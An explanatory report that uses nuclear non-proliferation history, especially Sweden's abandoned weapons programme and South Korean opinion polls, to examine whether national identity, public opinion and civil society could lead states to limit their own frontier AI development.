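# National identity, public opinion and civil society as sources of restraint in frontier AI

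## How could identity, public opinion or protest limit a country's own frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes in defining the term that such models could have dangerous capabilities. That possibility is the usual reason for wanting to limit them. A government that wants slower or safer development can pressure other states through treaties, export controls or threats, and it can also restrain its own laboratories. A voluntary national limit is a restriction that a state places on AI development under its own jurisdiction without outside compulsion.

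Nuclear weapons are the best-studied precedent for states accepting limits on a technology while their competitors carry on. Some thirty states had the means to build them by the mid-1990s, yet fewer than ten have an arsenal. Part of the reason seems to be how countries saw themselves, what their publics wanted and who campaigned. Research on AI has made little use of this domestic side of nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI governance and sorted them under early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, with no separate heading for identity, public opinion or protest.

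### What counts as a limit

A ban on development forbids anyone within a state's jurisdiction to train certain models, regardless of who would use them. It might cover every model above some level of capability, or only attempts to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rules on selling or using AI differ because a company can obey them and keep training. A government may require safety tests before a product goes on sale, or keep AI out of police work, without restricting training. Such rules can still have effects far beyond the country's borders if its market is large, because foreign companies must follow them to sell there. This influence is called regulatory power. But the rules limit development only where they make training unlawful or no longer worth the money.

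Declining to fund a national model is weaker still. Some governments pursue sovereign AI, a policy of securing national control over AI models, computing capacity or other inputs. Rejecting such a policy is a real choice, but it leaves private firms free to build what they like, and a finance ministry may make that choice for reasons unrelated to restraint.

A country may also go without frontier AI because it cannot build it, and this inability is easy to mistake for principle. Renunciation is a decision not to acquire a technology that the state could acquire, so a government without the chips, electricity, money or engineers cannot renounce frontier AI. A state has latent capability if it does not own a technology but has the skills, materials and facilities to build it soon after deciding to. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) cites an estimate that about thirty countries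 could have produced nuclear weapons in a crash programme. *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2006) uses a checklist to identify such countries: experience in mining and metallurgy, 200 megawatts of installed electrical capacity, domestic production of steel, nitric acid and electronic ignition, a heavy construction industry, and scientists and engineers with three years' experience of running a reactor. A checklist for frontier AI would have advanced chips near the top. It would also need revising every year because the frontier keeps moving, unlike the standard set by the 1945 bomb.

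In late 2026 few states have frontier AI to give up. American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable publicly available models. Chinese companies build the best models that anyone can download and run, which are some months behind. The United States could therefore renounce frontier AI in the full sense, and China could renounce its attempt to catch up. A middle power, meaning a state other than these two with real diplomatic or industrial weight, could at most give up a latent capability or a plan to acquire one. The United States would thus give up much more than Canada would by making the same declaration.

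### Sagan's three models

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, challenged what he called the security model of why states seek nuclear weapons. Most policymakers in Washington and most scholars of international relations believed that states seek the bomb when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet in another way, and otherwise do without it. Sagan added a domestic politics model and a norms model.

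Under the security model, a state whose rival acquires nuclear weapons must find a counterweight. A strong state builds its own weapons, while a weak one relies on a nuclear ally and worries whether the ally would keep its word. Each new arsenal alarms another neighbour, so the American bomb led to the Soviet one, and then to those of China, India and Pakistan. In this model, states show restraint because the threat has faded or an ally's guarantee is good enough. Sagan's main complaint is about the evidence. Leaders have every reason to claim that they acted for the nation's safety, and historians who already know how a decision came out can nearly always find a threat, or the easing of one, at about the right date. He describes this as working backwards, which is just as tempting for anyone who wants to credit a peace movement with restraint.

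The domestic politics model starts with people inside the state who stand to gain from building the bomb. Sagan lists the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose parties or voters favour the bomb. India is his main case. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, but India did not start a crash programme in response. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought an arsenal too expensive. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and quoted a much lower price, and Shastri agreed to a secret project to prepare a test. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped the preparations. After Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a test won over Indira Gandhi, and they carried it out in May 1974. The defence minister learned of the final decision only about ten days before the test, and the foreign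 minister 48 hours before. Such short notice would be odd if the government was responding to a military threat. Gandhi's government had been deeply unpopular, and its support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan does not claim to have proved a domestic motive, because Gandhi asked no questions at the crucial meetings and never explained why she approved the test.

Domestic politics can also end a nuclear weapons programme. In September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, F. W. de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling South Africa's six nuclear devices. Officials burned the programme's records before the public learned that it existed. Sagan infers that the white government feared leaving the bomb to the African National Congress. He admits that the domestic politics model lacks a theory of when one coalition will beat another.

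In the norms model, governments want nuclear weapons because they believe modern states have them. The weapons serve some of the same purposes as a flag, a national airline or an Olympic team. Norms are shared standards of what a state in a given position ought to do, and they change. A nuclear test brought prestige in the 1960s but disgrace by the 1990s. Sagan attributes this change to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states pledged not to acquire them.

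He supports the model by comparing France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden, which could all have built the bomb. All of them had reason to worry about the Soviet Union and to doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war for them, but only France built it. When a French strategist sent Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the one important question was whether France would remain France.

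Ukraine, by contrast, inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and had given up the last of them by June 1996, although public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Ukrainian politicians had promised in 1990 to be non-nuclear, largely to set themselves apart from Moscow, and anyone who later wanted to keep the weapons had to argue for breaking that promise. Foreign money and the threat of economic isolation also mattered a great deal. Sagan thinks the NPT made that threat more credible and the money easier to accept. Ukraine is a doubtful example of voluntary renunciation because the outside pressure was strong and, as Hymans points out, Kyiv never had operational control of the weapons.

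Sagan concluded that each model explains some cases well and others badly. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, however, compares historical cases and concludes that neither domestic politics nor norms can replace security as the main explanation, because security considerations lie behind both. The same objection applies to AI. A public that feels threatened by a rival's models may want fewer restraints at home, and an explanation based only on domestic debate would miss the reason.

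### Leaders, norms and coalitions

National identity usually means a widely shared view within a country of what kind of state it is and how such a state behaves. Jacques Hymans finds this too loose to explain a choice. A shared identity may keep some options from being considered, but several remain, and people in the same country interpret its history differently. In his chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, Hymans therefore looks at what the individual leader believes about the nation's values and its rightful rank.

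The leader forms this belief by comparing the nation with a particular rival or group of rivals in two ways. The first is by values and interests. Hymans calls the leader's view sportsmanlike if it treats the two sides as different but with something larger in common, and oppositional if it treats them as opposed. The second is by standing. A nationalist, in Hymans's use of the word, thinks the nation is at least the rival's equal, while a subaltern leader thinks it is naturally lower. Combining the two distinctions gives four types.

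| Leader's conception | Typical emotions | Seeks the bomb? | Wants independent nuclear technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely; wants an ally's protection | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Fear makes a leader rate the threat higher, miss nuances and feel an urgent need to act. Pride adds confidence that the country can manage the technology without accidents, and a wish to do it alone. Together, they lead to a quick decision to build the bomb, with little weighing of alternatives. Hymans thinks this decision is almost assured once an oppositional nationalist takes power, provided that the country has some nuclear experience and a fairly intense rivalry, and that the leader has firm control of the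 state.

A proud but unafraid leader may spend heavily on national technology, and resent foreign rules about it, without wanting nuclear weapons. Spending on sovereign AI could similarly reflect a wish for independence, without any plan to compete at the frontier. It would still build latent capability that a successor could use to compete.

Hymans studied Argentina, Australia, France and India, all of which had the technical means to build nuclear weapons. He argues more broadly that most leaders never much wanted the bomb. American estimates in the 1960s predicted between fifteen and twenty-five nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, named eight likely candidates for the coming decade: China, Sweden, India, Japan, South Africa, West Germany, Israel and Australia. Half of them never built it. Far more states could build the bomb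 than had done so even before the mid-1970s, when the NPT began to influence governments' decisions, so Hymans doubts that the treaty explains the gap. This history is less reassuring about AI, because AI offers leaders commercial rewards that the bomb never did.

Explaining nuclear decisions by a leader's view of the nation is prone to hindsight bias, because it is easy to find fear and pride in a leader's speeches once that leader has built the bomb. A fair test has to establish the leader's view from material that predates the nuclear decision, preferably on another subject.

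Maria Rost Rublee gives more weight to the international setting. Her *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) studies Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany and distinguishes three ways in which a norm can restrain a government. Under persuasion, officials come to want something different. Under social conformity, they still want nuclear weapons but abstain because they value the approval this brings or wish to avoid the consequences of disapproval. Under identification, they follow the example of a country that matters to them, out of desire or habit. The distinction affects how long restraint will last, because a government that merely conforms has a reason to reconsider when the approval stops.

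Several social influences contributed to Japan's nuclear restraint. *Social psychology can be used to understand nuclear restraint* (2008), a summary of Rublee's research, describes the role of identification, since Japan defined itself in relation to the United States. Rublee finds persuasion more important, because Japanese policymakers had come to hold an idea of a successful state that did not include nuclear weapons. Consistency also contributed. People dislike contradicting a public commitment, so signing the NPT had largely settled the question for Japan. No treaty like the NPT exists for frontier AI, so a government that wanted to appear responsible would have a much less definite standard to meet.

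In *Author's Response*, Etel Solingen focuses on ruling coalitions. She argues that leaders who seek power through growth and integration in the world economy avoid nuclear weapons because of the economic, political and reputational harm, while leaders who reject integration have less to lose. Sagan uses her work to explain why Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear programmes. No threat had receded, but their new civilian governments drew support from banks and exporters.

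Rebecca Davis Gibbons disputes much of this. According to a review of her book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the decisions of Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba about joining the NPT depended more on American influence than on security, ideas of fairness or domestic economics. Rublee and Gibbons therefore explain Japan's decision differently, and how voluntary Japan's restraint was depends on which of them is right.

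### How a domestic force could reach a decision

National identity would limit frontier AI by making it seem wrong for the country. People share an idea of what their country is, such as a neutral state or a great power, and politicians and intellectuals argue that frontier AI doesn't fit that idea. If they win the argument, ministers and officials stop treating the technology as a normal option. Nobody commissions a feasibility study, or an official who proposes one has to justify raising the question. Eventually the government declines to start a programme or lets an existing one lapse.

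The best evidence that identity restrained a country would be a record of private deliberation in which officials rejected the technology as out of character, before the decision and against the interest of their own departments. Comparing countries with similar threats and different self-images, as Sagan does with France and its neighbours, also helps, though it cannot show what anyone was thinking. The explanation is weaker if talk of national character appears only in speeches after the event, or if both camps appeal to the same identity, as Swiss supporters and opponents of a nuclear bomb both appealed to neutrality. Identity may then have shaped the language of the debate while something else decided the outcome. A national self-image can also push a country towards building the weapon, most clearly in the case of de Gaulle's France.

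For public opinion to restrain a government, enough people must hold a view and care about it. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, and a large majority with low salience does not worry politicians. Party leaders must also see a danger to their votes or to party unity, as Sweden's Social Democrats did when nuclear weapons divided them in the 1950s. Only then do they change course, and they may do no more than postpone a decision. What people think can depend on how politicians and campaigners present the issue: in surveys and experiments cited by Uppsala University (2026), people took international norms into account when judging foreign policy.

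Party minutes that discuss lost seats or a coming split would be good evidence for this chain. So would a policy change that came shortly before an election, if the government had no other reason to make it. Polls alone prove little. Ukraine's parliament gave up nuclear weapons after public support for keeping them had risen. In India, the nuclear test influenced public opinion. The government prepared it in secret, and 90 per cent of the people who heard about it afterwards told pollsters they were proud. A government that expects such approval has a reason to go ahead.

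Campaigners depend on others to make the decision. Civil society (organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, churches, unions and scientific associations) can offer arguments that legislators lack the time or knowledge to develop. It can also find allies in a party, a ministry or a laboratory, and with their help cause delay through a petition, a court case or a two-year inquiry. Delay matters only if something changes in the meantime, such as costs rising, a treaty opening for signature or a sympathetic minister taking office. Indian officials who opposed building a nuclear bomb delayed it for nearly a decade after China's first nuclear test but did not prevent it.

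Evidence that a campaign influenced a decision would include its arguments appearing in official papers, legislators who changed sides and gave the campaign as their reason, or a decision delayed because of it. If the government had already dropped the plan because of cost, or if countries without a campaign dropped theirs at the same time, the campaign probably made little difference. Sagan is sceptical about how far private groups can spread a norm without powerful states behind them. Opponents of slavery built support for ending it, but the Union army and the British navy did much of the enforcing. But Sagan also thinks the NPT strengthened opponents of the bomb inside each country, by giving diplomats a career interest in the treaty and by supporting a network of private organisations around it. Expertise and good connections are equally useful to supporters of the bomb, as Bhabha's lobbying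 in New Delhi shows.

### South Korea, where the public wants the bomb

South Korea is the clearest present-day example of public opinion pushing towards the acquisition of nuclear weapons. In late August 2026 Gallup Korea asked 1,001 adults whether the country should have its own nuclear weapons, and 65 per cent agreed while 30 per cent did not. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of the opposition People Power Party's supporters were in favour, as were 60 per cent of the ruling Democratic Party's, so neither party has a mostly anti-nuclear following to protect. More than half of the respondents did not believe that North Korea posed a real risk of starting a war, and 58 per cent of them still wanted nuclear weapons, so fear of invasion explains only part of the result. Gallup infers that many see the weapons as a strategic deterrent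 and not as weapons for use.

The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in February, found still higher support for a South Korean bomb, at a record 80 per cent. Support fell to 63 per cent if the bomb brought international sanctions, and to 52.2 per cent if American forces left the country. Confidence that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea also rose, by ten points to about 59 per cent. This fits poorly with a simple version of the security model, in which a more believable American guarantee should reduce support for a national arsenal.

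Other researchers have found the public less determined. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, support for nuclear armament fell from about 60 per cent to 36 or 37 per cent when sanctions were mentioned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. The institute had recorded 71.3 per cent support two years earlier, and its researchers concluded that domestic politicisation had moved opinion more than North Korean threats, NK News reported. The two institutes' results show how much the headline figure depends on whether respondents are thinking about consequences such as sanctions. They don't establish a trend, because different wording can easily change answers about hypothetical sanctions.

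A majority in favour of limiting frontier AI should not be expected to produce a limit on its own, even if it is large and lasts for years. South Korea still has no nuclear weapons, although every Asan Institute poll on the subject between 2010 and 2025 found a majority in favour of them, never below 54.8 per cent.

### Ability, decision and cause

The statement that a country held back for domestic reasons contains several claims, and they call for different evidence.

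A state has renounced a technology only if it could have built it at the time of the decision. Sincere disapproval is not enough, and neither is being able to build it ten years later. The ability to build depends on reactors, materials and experienced staff for nuclear weapons, and on chips, power, money and researchers for frontier AI.

Governments do not always announce a decision not to develop a technology. They may postpone the work, cut its budget, sign a treaty, or continue research under a more modest name. A postponement may become a renunciation or preserve the option, depending on whether the government gave up facilities, staff or legal freedom it would need to start again. For AI, a rule about sales or a refused subsidy does not count as a decision against development unless training stops.

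To judge whether domestic forces changed that decision, we have to judge what would have happened without them, and Sagan concedes in the case of Ukraine that nobody can do this with certainty. The order of events, comparisons with similar countries and the private papers of the people who decided all help. It also helps to check whether security, cost or pressure from a powerful ally could explain the outcome. If one of these would have led to the same decision at about the same time, even large protests and sincere public opinion may not have changed what the government did.

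## Why did Sweden give up its plans for nuclear weapons?

Sweden worked on nuclear weapons for more than twenty years but never decided to build one. Its military leaders asked for a first study within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Over the following years, Swedish engineers built a reactor programme that could have supplied plutonium for bombs, and the country argued about whether to use it for that purpose. The argument was fiercest inside the Social Democratic Party, which led the government throughout. On 19 August 1968 the government signed the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons.

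Opposition at home clearly slowed Sweden's plans for nuclear weapons. American policy, disputes over the defence budget and the price of reactor fuel also worked against them, and historians have to judge how much each contributed.

### Reactors for electricity and plutonium

The Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA) did the weapons research. Its first report, in 1948, was optimistic. Sweden had good scientists and large deposits of low-grade uranium, and the main obstacle was the cost of the industry it would need. A state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, already existed to develop civilian nuclear power. In 1949 the two organisations divided the work (Thomas Jonter, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, 2019). FOA would study weapons, and the company would build reactors and a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. The power programme could then supply plutonium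 for bombs if parliament, the Riksdag, asked for them.

This plan determined the type of reactor. Most reactors today use ordinary water to slow down neutrons and need enriched uranium as fuel. Heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, some of which turns into plutonium. Swedish planners thought importing uranium for a weapons programme would be too difficult because American export controls were strict. Heavy-water reactors let them use Swedish ore. They still needed heavy water, which they intended to buy from Norway and hoped to make one day at Ljungaverk, in northern Sweden.

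By 1955 FOA had concluded that Sweden could make a weapon once it had the plutonium. Its scientists drew up a programme for 100 tactical weapons, to be used against an invading force rather than distant cities. Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, dates Sweden's latent capability to that year, two years earlier than the usual estimate, which came from a dissertation based on open sources. Jonter read FOA's declassified files. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate had commissioned his study to help show international inspectors that the weapons work had ended.

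Sweden therefore had the option of building the bomb when it gave up its plans, but doing so would still have taken time and money. Even in 1968 it had no reprocessing plant, no secure supply of heavy water and no aircraft fully adapted to carry the weapons. It never built the plant at Ljungaverk.

### A general makes the plans public

Until the mid-1950s only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the plans. The head of the air force, Bengt Nordenskiöld, said publicly in 1952 that Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons. The serious debate began in 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, recommended them in a published defence report, ÖB-54. He argued that they would be useful mainly against an invasion and might also deter one.

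Jonter concludes from the Swedish case that because a nuclear weapon takes a long time to develop, opponents of the weapon have more chance to organise the more open and democratic a country is. Sweden fits this pattern only from 1954. For the nine years before that, it explored the bomb with little public discussion even though it was a democracy, and the person who ended the secrecy supported the weapon. India prepared its test in secret, so outside opponents never had a similar chance to organise.

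Once the plans were public, the parties had to take positions. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals leaned that way without committing themselves, and the Centre Party was undecided. Some leading Social Democrats wanted the bomb, others didn't, and the party's pacifist wing opposed any expansion of the armed forces. The Federation of Social Democratic Women belonged to this wing, and under its chair, Inga Thorsson, it became the strongest voice against nuclear weapons. It had an advantage over any outside campaign because a public quarrel with it would mean a split in the prime minister's own party.

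Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured a Swedish bomb. He knew more about the subject than most heads of government. He had studied physics at university, kept an old college friend, the physicist Torsten Gustafson, as his personal adviser on nuclear matters, and talked to Niels Bohr and Patrick Blackett about nuclear research. He did not want an open debate and hoped his party would agree in private before he negotiated with the Liberals and Conservatives.

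No agreement was in sight when the party board formally took up the question in February 1956, so Erlander proposed postponing the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about what production would require, and that a Swedish decision could complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and encourage other countries to build bombs.

Both factions could accept a delay because it gave opponents time to campaign and work for disarmament abroad, and supporters time to continue the technical preparations. The meeting was still heated. Thorsson announced that her federation would publicly oppose the bomb, and she and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, walked out. But Erlander persuaded the board to postpone the decision until 1958.

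### The "protection" programme

By 1958 FOA's scientists were confident that Sweden could build nuclear bombs. The government presented two research programmes. The "device" programme (the "loading" programme in Jonter's earlier study) would go ahead if the Riksdag chose to acquire nuclear weapons. If it refused, the "protection" programme would study how to defend the country against a nuclear attack. Erlander's government recommended the protection programme and said it was too early for a final decision on the bomb.

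The Riksdag agreed in July 1958. The Liberals and the Centre Party accepted that a decision would be premature. The Conservatives declared that they wanted tactical nuclear weapons but did not press for a final vote.

In its bill, the government justified the delay by claiming that research was not yet advanced enough for parliament to decide. Jonter concludes from FOA's files that it was. Divisions in the Social Democratic Party explain the delay better, since a vote either way could have split the party.

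That December Erlander announced a party committee on the question. He chaired it himself and appointed members from both camps. A year later it recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s, when international developments would show whether Sweden could be safe without nuclear arms. In the meantime, nobody was to do research aimed directly at making nuclear arms possible to manufacture. Studying what a bomb would do to a Swedish harbour requires learning a good deal about how bombs work, and the committee admitted that it had trouble separating defensive from offensive research.

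FOA used this freedom to study weapon designs and calculate what production would cost. Jonter finds that it exceeded the limits of the protection programme at least a couple of times. He suspects that the government adopted the term "protection research" to escape criticism while work on construction continued. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped him get the files declassified, disagreed with this part of the study. In 1960 the Riksdag also loosened the limits by approving a wider definition of protection research, because FOA and several politicians thought the original one too narrow to keep the option of building weapons open.

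The 1958 vote therefore postponed the decision, although it looked like a refusal. In *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*, Jonter and Rosengren (2013) describe Swedish policy before 1968 as double-track, with diplomats working for an international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons while FOA preserved the means to build them in case the diplomats failed. A government that banned training frontier AI but allowed research on defences against it would have to draw the same kind of line between permitted and forbidden work.

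### Did public opinion lead the government or follow it?

The delay gave opponents time to organise outside parliament. Thorsson held grassroots meetings around the country. Labour unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups publicly opposed the bomb. In 1958, 21 well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis for a campaign group, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons, or AMSA. It recruited people with a fairly broad range of political views and sent prominent academics and cultural figures to speak in debates. To protect its reputation, it did not let communists speak for it or hold prominent positions.

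Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959, or more than one a day. The number doesn't show which side the articles took, but the issue was clearly prominent.

In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported acquiring nuclear weapons, 36 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent were unsure. By 1965, only 17 per cent supported it, 69 per cent opposed it and 14 per cent were unsure. Much of this shift must have come from falling support among people who had favoured the bomb, or among the groups they belonged to, because the undecided share fell by only ten points while opposition rose by 33.

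Erlander first postponed the decision in February 1956, before the public had turned against the bomb. More than a year later, supporters still slightly outnumbered opponents, so he was not responding to an anti-nuclear majority. His own doubts began in 1957. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that he now thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce both national and international security. The polling figures don't show whether most Swedes agreed by then, because they include no polls from between 1957 and 1965.

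The government also helped change the public's mind. Undén had opposed the weapons plans since the early 1950s. When Sweden took a seat on the United Nations Security Council in January 1957, it proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests, and Jonter credits Undén's disarmament work over the next few years with greatly influencing Swedish opinion. By 1965 people had heard the foreign ministry argue against nuclear weapons for most of a decade, so the 69 per cent is partly a result of government policy.

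Jonter writes that criticism inside the party and in the press, together with the grassroots campaign, forced Erlander into the compromise of 1958. Erlander's diary from the period shows him unsure how to handle a conflict that might split the party. In his memoirs, published in 1976, he recalled that he "needed considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" to reach a satisfactory position. The diary is better evidence, because by 1976 he knew the outcome and had a reason to present his hesitation as wisdom.

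A determined, well-placed minority therefore moved the government first, and the wider public came round later, with some encouragement from ministers. Erlander made this easier by not telling even other leading Social Democrats that he had turned against the bomb, and by opening the question to public discussion, which left Thorsson and Undén free to campaign. By the time the postponed decision was due in the mid-1960s, opponents outnumbered supporters by four to one, and a government that still wanted the bomb would have found it much harder to say so than in 1956.

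### Fighter aircraft, reactor fuel and American missiles

The armed forces had firmly favoured nuclear weapons, but their agreement broke down in the early 1960s, partly because American thinking changed. The Kennedy administration was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of destroying an enemy's territory with nuclear weapons at the start of a war. Swedish planners began to expect nuclear weapons to have a smaller role, although they still wanted to keep the option.

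Money divided the armed forces further. The navy and the other forces expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear funds and feared for their own budgets. The air force also had doubts, because it might have to cut or cancel the new fighter aircraft it was paying for to afford the bomb. In 1965 the commander-in-chief, whose predecessor's report had opened the debate eleven years earlier, called the nuclear question a political matter and asked only for money to continue research.

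American policy affected Sweden's choice of reactors. At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium, partly to discourage other countries from building weapons. Buyers had to promise not to use the uranium for bombs. It fueled light-water reactors, whose spent fuel is harder to get weapons material from than that of heavy-water reactors. Heavy-water reactors now looked too expensive for generating electricity, and by the middle of the 1960s Sweden had switched to light-water reactors. Of its two heavy-water reactors, Ågesta ran for civilian purposes only, partly on American heavy water, and Marviken never went into operation.

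The original plan depended on getting plutonium from a power programme that the country wanted anyway. Once that programme no longer needed heavy-water reactors, the military would have had to justify the reactors on military grounds alone, just when the armed services were quarrelling over money.

Sweden also depended on the United States for missiles, which it had permission to buy and manufacture. This gave Washington another way to persuade it. By 1960 the American government firmly opposed a Swedish bomb because it feared that if a peaceful democracy acquired nuclear weapons, many other countries would follow.

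Some Swedes also came to believe that the United States would protect them. In a 1960 paper, the US National Security Council held that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or UN response, if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this, but the Swedish military command noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo*, a Polish analysis published in March 2026, states that Sweden secretly received American guarantees, including nuclear ones. It cites no document for this, so Jonter's more cautious account is safer to rely on. The difference matters less for explaining Sweden's decision, because believing in American protection could reassure the generals whether or not a guarantee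 existed.

### Which causes mattered most

Historians don't agree on how to rank the causes. Jonter names three: rising public opposition, American discouragement, and the difficulty of developing civilian nuclear power while keeping the weapons option open. He also finds it hard to imagine that Sweden would have changed course without Erlander's skilful management. OSW lists economic, political-military and social factors, beginning with the expense of maintaining both nuclear weapons and large conventional forces.

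The split among the Social Democrats is the best explanation of why Erlander didn't seek a majority for the bomb in 1956. The military still wanted it, cheap American fuel had not yet arrived, and the United States had not yet decided to oppose it firmly. The Conservatives were in favour and the Liberals were sympathetic, so if his own party had been united behind the bomb, Erlander could probably have found a majority for it.

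Party opposition explains much less about the 1960s, when the bomb's supporters lost interest. AMSA was unlikely to persuade the air force or the Conservative Party. Competition for money, the change of reactors and belief in American protection better explain why these supporters stopped asking for nuclear weapons. Opponents prevented a decision to acquire the bomb during the years when one was most likely, and conditions then changed so much that hardly anyone wanted to reopen the question.

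American pressure contributed to Sweden's restraint, but it came mostly as an offer of cheap fuel and modern missiles with conditions attached. Sweden was free to refuse, so its restraint counts as voluntary. Nobody can prove whether the United States would have stopped a Swedish bomb programme if the Riksdag had approved one in 1958. It could certainly have made a bomb expensive, but by the time American opposition hardened, the programme would have had money, staff and political sponsors, and would have been harder to abandon than a set of studies.

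Erlander's policy of delay also carried a risk for those who opposed the bomb. The 1959 committee made the final decision depend on how safe the world looked in the mid-1960s, and FOA went on preparing. If the Soviet Union had been more threatening and no treaty had been in sight, the same policy might have led to a Swedish arsenal.

### Disarmament as "an exit"

Most of Sweden's reputation as a peace-loving advocate of nuclear disarmament developed after it had decided against the bomb, so that reputation does little to explain the decisions. Sweden had been at peace since the early nineteenth century, but it protected its neutrality with conscription and with military spending per head that was among the highest in Europe. A country with no allies could as easily have regarded nuclear weapons as a natural part of its defences.

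Disarmament became national policy only in the early 1960s. In 1961 Undén asked Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, to develop a disarmament programme. The result was the Undén Plan, which proposed a voluntary club of states without nuclear weapons. Denmark, Norway, Canada and Finland supported the plan, but the United States and many of its allies opposed it, and it never took effect. In 1962 Sweden joined the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, a UN negotiating body in Geneva, where Myrdal led Sweden's work.

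During the NPT negotiations, Swedish diplomats asked for the ban on new nuclear states to be combined with a complete ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of material for bombs. They obtained neither, but with other states they secured an article obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Alva Myrdal shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize for her work on disarmament.

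*Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025) describes this diplomacy as "an exit" from the weapons plans, because both sides of the debate could support it. Those who had wanted the bomb did not have to admit they had lost the argument. They could support a policy that still promised security and used Swedish technical knowledge internationally. After 1968, conservatives, liberals and social democrats all backed it.

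National identity therefore cannot explain the postponements of 1956 and 1958, when only one faction, represented by Undén and Thorsson, supported disarmament. But national identity may well have helped make the outcome permanent. By 1965 Sweden had spent three years in Geneva urging the great powers to disarm, and building a bomb would have publicly contradicted that position. Rublee found the same pressure to be consistent in Japan.

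### Joining a nuclear alliance

The end of the Cold War made disarmament policy much less urgent for Sweden. Maj-Britt Theorin, the government's disarmament representative, left the post in 1991, and neither the incoming Conservative-led government nor the Social Democratic one that followed in 1994 appointed a successor. Under later centre-right governments, Sweden also withdrew from two disarmament groups. In 2009 it left a group of countries working to take nuclear weapons off high alert, and in 2013 it left the New Agenda Coalition, a disarmament alliance it had helped to found.

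A Social Democratic foreign minister, Margot Wallström, began reviving the policy in 2014. Sweden helped negotiate the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons but declined to sign it. Opponents argued that signing would endanger cooperation with NATO, and a government inquiry agreed that it would harm Swedish security. Thus, even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Sweden's disarmament identity had come to depend on which party governed, and the country had put military cooperation ahead of disarmament in an important decision.

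After the invasion a Social Democratic government applied to join NATO. Sweden became a member in 2024, which brought it under the American nuclear umbrella and gave it a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies discuss nuclear policy. The government that applied had declared that it did not agree to the deployment of nuclear weapons in Sweden, but Brodén and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Sweden, unlike Finland, had no law against nuclear weapons on its soil. Sweden's defence agreement with the United States gives American forces access to 17 Swedish bases and, unlike Norway's and Denmark's agreements, contains no explicit nuclear restriction. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said in 2024 that there should be no reason to store American nuclear weapons in Sweden in peacetime, which does not rule out storing them there in wartime.

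In October 2025, Swedish Gripen fighters practised escorting and protecting aircraft on nuclear missions for the first time, as part of a NATO exercise. A year later, Regeringskansliet's *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (2026) announced that Gripens and military personnel would take part in that autumn's Steadfast Noon, an annual NATO exercise.

By then a wider debate had begun. On 10 January 2026 the newspaper Dagens Nyheter published an article whose authors wanted Swedes to discuss acquiring their own nuclear weapons or joining a Nordic nuclear force. They doubted that Europe could rely on the United States and worried about who might govern France and Britain. They argued that Sweden should lead the discussion because it had nuclear expertise, an advanced arms industry and experience from its old weapons programme. Later that month Kristersson confirmed talks with Paris and London about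 extending their nuclear protection to other European states. In February the chief of defence, Michael Claesson, suggested considering a European deterrent to reduce dependence on the United States. The defence minister, Pål Jonson, said that month that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime, but did not specify whose.

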